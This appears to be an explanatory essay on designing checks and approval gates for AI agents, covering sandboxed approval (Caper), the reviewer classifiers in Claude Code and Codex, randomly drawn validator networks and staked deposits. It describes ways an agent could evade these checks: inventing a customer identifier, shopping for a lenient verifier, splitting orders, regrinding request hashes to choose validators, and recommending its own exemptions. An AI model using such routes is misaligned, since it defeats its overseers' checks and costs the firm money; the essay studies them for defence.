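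The most common violation was an invented identifier. In one run without a reviewer, a customer hesitated to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" at ZIP code 12345, and the test system accepted it. A reviewer that reads only text can't easily tell an invented identifier from a real one, particularly if it runs on the same model as the agent. Sah and colleagues propose using ordinary code to check whether each identifier appeared in an earlier response from the system. They did not test this, and larger models might do better even without it.

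### Judging what an action does

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested a gate with better evidence. A coding agent might propose the command "make clean && make", which normally deletes temporary files and rebuilds a program. What it deletes depends on a file in the project, and in one of their examples that file tells it to delete the source code. An approver that reads only the command can't know this. Their system, Caper, tries the command first:

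1. It saves a snapshot of the agent's workspace, which has no network access.
2. It runs the command there and records changed files, attempted connections and any reading of passwords or keys.
3. A separate model reads a short report of these effects, together with the user's request and the conversation, and allows or blocks the command.
4. Caper keeps the result if the model allows it. Otherwise, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

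Wu and colleagues prepared 102 tasks in which a normal-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. They paired each task with a harmless version that had the same request and command, so they could distinguish a well-informed approver from one that is merely strict.

| What the approver saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No approver | 71.6% | None |
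| The request, conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus a model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting a command's effects prevented slightly more harm than observing them, but it left the approver so uncertain that the approver blocked most of the harmless work. Seeing more of the conversation didn't help an approver that could already see the effects. An approver given only the command and its observed effects let harm through in 1.0 percent of the dangerous tasks and blocked none of their harmless twins.

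On a broader set of 682 tasks, harm fell from 19.7 percent without approval to 6.7 percent with Caper. The best existing system reduced it to 14.8 percent. The agent also safely completed fewer tasks with Caper, 48.6 percent compared with 57.4, because it more often declined or stopped to ask.

The timing of the judgment also mattered. A system called YoloFS shows the agent a summary of its changes after each command and lets it decide whether to undo them. In 36 of the 102 dangerous tasks, the agent never undid anything, and 33 of those tasks ended in harm. Some actions, such as sending a password to a stranger, also can't be undone.

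A payment is one of those effects, so the firm can't let the purchasing agent pay a supplier as an experiment and then restore a snapshot. Its gate has to rely on evidence collected before the payment. Caper also observes only one run of a command, and an attacker could write a tool that behaves well until it has left the sandbox. Wu and colleagues did not test Caper against such an attacker.

### When coding products call a reviewer

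The main coding products have moved in the same direction. In the auto mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, a second model called the classifier reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *Permission modes* gives a fixed order for deciding which actions it sees:

1. The software applies any rules that the user or organization has written to allow an action, block it or ask a person.
2. It allows actions that only read, and most file edits inside the working folder.
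3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier.

The agent has no part in this decision. The classifier's default rules also protect other people's checks by blocking the agent from approving its own code changes or turning off a project's automatic tests.

OpenAI's Codex uses a sandbox to trigger review. Under *Auto-review*, as it stood in May 2026, the agent works freely within limits on files and network access and must request approval to go beyond them. A separate reviewer agent decides whether to grant it. The working agent makes the request itself, but it gains nothing by skipping it, because the sandbox would block the action anyway.

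Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, separate the agent from the reviewer that approves its actions, because an agent trying to finish a task may treat an approval as one more obstacle. In their illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, the sandbox allowed 9,280 without review, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. They also warn that the reviewer never sees harm done inside the sandbox, so whoever sets the sandbox's limits decides what gets checked.

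Other products leave more to the user or the agent. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes a setting in which a model evaluates every tool call and passes those it does not approve to the user. According to Google's *Manage agent permissions*, Android Studio relies on permissions from the user but silently approves common commands. *Agent modes settings*, an unofficial and possibly outdated copy of the documentation for Google's Antigravity, lists an option called "Agent Decides", under which the agent still chooses when to ask for a review.

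The products also give their reviewers different evidence. Anthropic hides the results of the agent's tool calls from the classifier, so hostile text on a web page can't influence it directly. To make up for some of the lost information, Claude Code itself checks for unsaved work before a command that might destroy it, and gives the classifier the result. OpenAI's reviewer does see tool outputs, which provide more evidence but can also mislead it.

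Both products limit repeated attempts, which keeps an agent from retrying with the same checker until it gets approval by chance. Claude Code goes back to prompting the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and Codex interrupts the agent after three in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

A model can be better than a tired person at screening an agent's commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session where one approval request contained a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6 percent of the time, while a classifier model blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Testers who had already answered 50 or more requests caught only about 5 percent.

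Those commands looked dangerous as written. When Wu and colleagues tested auto mode on their hidden harms, with a different company's model as the classifier, 62.7 percent of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. A gate can be very good at catching commands that look dangerous and still miss those whose harmful effects aren't apparent from the text.

### A checker chosen by risk, paid from its own budget

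The firm in the purchasing example can take the choice of verifier away from the agent by setting a policy based on order size. The $60 check saved $100 on a $500 order, or a fifth of its value. If it saves the same share of every order, it is worth $60 only for orders above $300. The policy can therefore send those orders to the $60 verifier and smaller ones to a $2 verifier, which avoids wasting money on small orders. In *ERC-8004*, De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) also want stronger checks where more value is at risk.

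An agent could get around this policy by splitting a $500 order into two of $250, perhaps only because smaller orders go through faster. The policy should therefore apply to the total the agent has ordered from the same supplier.

The money for checks also needs protection. In *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, Zhu and Wang (2026) treat a budget as separate amounts, such as dollars, paid calls and permitted disclosures. An agent cannot convert one into another without separate authorization. The agent can propose spending, but only trusted software can issue, settle or refund credit, and a gateway carries out the action only with a valid permit.

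If an agent orders a $60 check and the reply gets lost, the system might refund the $60 after a timeout. If the verifier then delivers, the firm may pay for two checks with money meant for one. Zhu and Wang's system keeps the $60 reserved until it has proof that the check did or did not take place. It stayed within budget in tests with simulated crashes and lost messages. Zhu and Wang did not test whether agents with separate budgets check their work more often.

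A separate budget for checks removes the agent's reason to save on them, but it could also lead the agent to shop around more for a checker that passes its work. An agent that has $120 to spend only on checks, and can choose its checkers, can buy 60 verdicts at $2 each. If the checkers err independently, at least one of those verdicts will almost certainly be a false pass.

### One order, step by step

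With all five designs in place, the firm gives the purchasing agent $880 for parts and sets aside $120 for checks. The agent now wants to buy a $500 drill press from an unfamiliar supplier:

1. The agent submits the order. The payment service records the exact terms and holds the $500, and no instruction from the agent can release it.
2. The service applies the firm's policy. The order is above $300, so it draws one of the approved $60 verifiers at random.
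3. The service pays the verifier from the check budget. The agent could not have spent that $60 on parts, so it has nothing to gain from a cheaper check.
4. The verifier receives the order and the supplier's bank details from the service's records, then telephones the supplier and inspects a sample. The agent can add a note, which the service labels as the agent's own account.
5. The verifier sends its verdict to the payment service and the firm at the same time. A fail stays attached to the supplier, so the agent can't get a new draw by submitting the order again.

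The service records the terms before the verifier starts, so the agent can't adjust the record to suit whichever verifier it gets. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) uses the same order in its design for an economy of agents. The agents decide what work to do but not the rules for judging it, and they have to commit a record of the work before any evaluation begins.

The firm also needs a rule for when the $120 for checks runs out. If the service then releases payments unchecked, an agent could use up the budget on harmless orders before placing harmful ones. The service should hold payments until a person adds to the budget.

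It is less clear how much the agent should learn when it fails a check. A reason helps it find an honest alternative, and Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex found one after more than half of the denials it received. But a detailed reason also shows the agent what the verifier looks for. Claude Code usually gives only the name of the rule.

A supplier can still deceive an honest verifier, but the agent can no longer add to that risk by trying five verifiers and reporting only a passing result.

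### Drawing validators from a network

A firm with a handful of approved verifiers depends heavily on each of them. *ERC-8294*, a 2026 draft from the Pocket Network VNI Group, would let a network of validators take the place of the single validator in an ERC-8004 request:

1. The requester states a policy. It sets how many validators to draw, the minimum number of separate operators behind them, how many must answer, the deadline and how to combine the answers.
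2. The network refuses if it can't meet the policy. Otherwise, it selects the validators.
3. Each validator examines the work and signs its answer.
4. An aggregator bundles the signed answers and posts the combined verdict to the registry.

The minimum number of operators prevents one company from supplying all five validators under different names, but five companies could still run the same AI model. If the agent makes the request, it could ask for only one validator from one operator, so the payment service should set the policy itself or refuse verdicts obtained under a weaker one.

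A participant in the draft's public discussion asked whether anyone could tell if the aggregator had left out an answer. The reply was that nobody could from the bundle alone, because the signatures prove only that the included answers are genuine. Suppose a policy draws five validators, requires three answers and goes by the majority. If three validators answer "fail" and two answer "pass", the aggregator can drop two of the fails and post a valid bundle with two passes and one fail, and the supplier is approved.

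The reply offered three remedies:

- Compute the draw from the request and the public list of validators. Anyone can then work out who should have answered and notice who is missing.
- Have validators publish their answers themselves before the aggregator bundles them.
- Have each validator first post a commitment, a kind of sealed envelope that proves it has answered, and open it later.

With only the first remedy, outsiders would know that a validator's answer was missing, but not whether the aggregator had dropped it or the validator had been offline. The other two remedies can show which happened. A later contribution to the *ERC-8294* discussion suggests that the standard should require the bundle to include every answer, even those that disagree with the majority. That rule is sensible, but nobody could detect a breach without one of these remedies.

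### Why the draw should come after the request

Computing the draw from the request would let an agent choose its validators by trial and error. The draw would start from the request's hash, a long number that a standard formula produces from a text. Changing one character of the text gives a completely different hash, and so a different set of validators. Before filing the request, an agent can add a space, compute the new draw on its own machine, and repeat this until it likes the result.

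If ten of a network's 100 validators are lenient and each draw selects three, lenient validators have a majority in about 2.6 percent of draws. The agent would need to try about 39 wordings on average to get such a majority, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. Anyone who recomputed the draw afterwards would find nothing wrong with it.

The remedy is to use a random number that nobody knows until the request is final. *Verifiable Random Selection* (2023), from the internet standards body IETF, describes such a procedure for selecting committee members from volunteers. The organizers first publish the list of candidates, allow time for objections, and then freeze the list. They also announce the formula and which future public source will supply the random numbers. Once those numbers appear, anyone can repeat the calculation. For validators, the system would also have to freeze the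 request before the numbers appear.

Whoever produces the random number may still have some influence over it. In Ethereum, each participant who adds a block to the chain contributes to the randomness. A participant can withhold its contribution, though it then forfeits the block, according to an Ethereum Improvement Proposal. Being able to reject one draw would raise the probability of a lenient majority from 2.6 to about 5.1 percent. La Rocca and Aryaethn (2025) point out in *EIP-7998* that the value each participant signs is predictable, and propose a change that would prevent participants from knowing even their own contributions far in advance.

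The agent could get the same second chance by withdrawing a request when it dislikes the validators drawn and filing another. The system should therefore tie the draw to the order, as in the purchasing example, so that the same order always gets the same validators.

### When losing a deposit deters a false verdict

A random draw makes it harder to find a lenient validator, but the validator drawn may still take a bribe. Requiring a *staked deposit*, which the validator loses for a false verdict, can make bribery unprofitable. In the *ERC-8004* discussion thread, the developers of the AgentChain system describe using deposits for computing jobs. A worker locks up collateral and returns a result, which anyone can dispute during a set period. If someone does, the two sides narrow their disagreement to a single step of the computation, which takes 11 rounds for a job of four billion steps. Proof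 of that step shows who was right, and the loser forfeits the collateral to the winner.

As with a back-check penalty, the deposit times the chance of losing it must exceed the gain from the false verdict. But a validator can lose the same deposit only once. If a validator with a $5,000 deposit has 100 verdicts open at once and sells a false pass on each for $60, it makes $6,000 and comes out ahead even if it is certain to lose the deposit. The deposit therefore has to grow with the number and value of open verdicts, or the network has to limit how many a validator can have open.

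Someone also has to look for false verdicts. If repeating a job costs a watcher $10 and a successful dispute earns $5,000, watching is profitable only when more than one verdict in 500 is false. Deposits that deter most false verdicts could therefore lead watchers to quit, making false verdicts safe to issue again. To prevent this, the firm can pay for back-checks of a random sample of verdicts, whether or not they find anything.

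Repeating a computation can't settle whether a supplier is genuine or a contract is fair. A network could instead treat disagreement with the majority as proof of error, but then a validator that noticed something the others missed would lose its deposit, and validators would learn to guess what the rest will say. Deposits, like back-checks, suit checks that an outsider can repeat and get the same answer.

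The ERC-8294 group acknowledges that a validator who has lost everything and abandons its address loses nothing further. The network must therefore hold the deposit for as long as a fault may take to appear. For the workshop's parts, that is at least the two weeks until delivery. Tying up $5,000 at 8 percent interest costs a validator $400 a year, which its customers will pay through higher fees.

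### Delay, false alarms and lost knowledge

Caper's median delay was 3.2 seconds per command, which few users would notice. A $60 verifier that telephones a supplier may take a day, and the price may have changed by then. The firm can reduce such delays by checking suppliers before it needs them, but a supplier that was honest when checked may not be honest months later.

False alarms can do more damage than delay does. In OpenAI's tests, the Codex reviewer approved 99.1 percent of real requests that users had approved and stopped 90.3 percent of artificial cases in which the agent went too far. If one in 1,000 reviewed requests were harmful, the reviewer would deny about ten of the 1,000, only one of them correctly. A person who has to look at all ten may stop reading them carefully.

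People also find ways around a check that interrupts them too often. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python code, which can do almost anything. OpenAI accepted that its automatic code reviewer would miss somewhat more faults in exchange for fewer false alarms, because "a system that is slow, noisy, or cumbersome will be bypassed".

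A fixed policy also makes no use of what the agent knows about its own work, which is the main argument for letting it choose its checks. The firm can keep part of that benefit by letting the agent request more checks than the policy requires, but never fewer. An agent that doubts a $40 supplier could request the $60 inspection. The firm would need to cap such requests, since the extra checks are paid for out of the same $120.

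Hedwig tries to recover local knowledge by learning from the developer's decisions, and it asks less often about kinds of change that the developer has regularly approved. In the test, it still stopped four times for a permissive developer who, according to the AI judge, needed no interruptions. Learning from approvals is also risky because a developer who clicks "yes" out of habit will teach the system to stop asking.

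### Whoever writes the policy

These designs give control over checks to whoever sets the $300 limit, approves the verifiers and decides which records count. Those people or companies may share the agent's interests, and they could weaken the checks without influencing any verdict. For example, a purchasing manager with a deadline might raise the limit to $600, and a payment service that earns commissions might approve only lenient verifiers.

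In the coding products, users write many of the rules for their agents. Anthropic's auto mode sets aside the broadest of these rules because they would let commands skip the classifier entirely. OpenAI lets a company set requirements that override a user's review policy. *Running Codex safely* shows that OpenAI does this for its own staff, who can't run Codex outside the sandbox.

The agent may also influence the policy. OpenAI's documentation suggests asking Codex to analyze past reviews before changing the policy or permissions. This is practical, because few people will read thousands of log entries, but it lets the supervised agent recommend which of its actions need no check. The firm should at least have someone else compare the recommendation with a sample of the log.

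The agent should have no way to edit the policy, and the firm should keep a dated record of every change and who made it. The firm can also send a few randomly chosen orders below $300 for the $60 inspection. If many of those suppliers are bogus, the limit is too high, whatever reason the manager gave for it.
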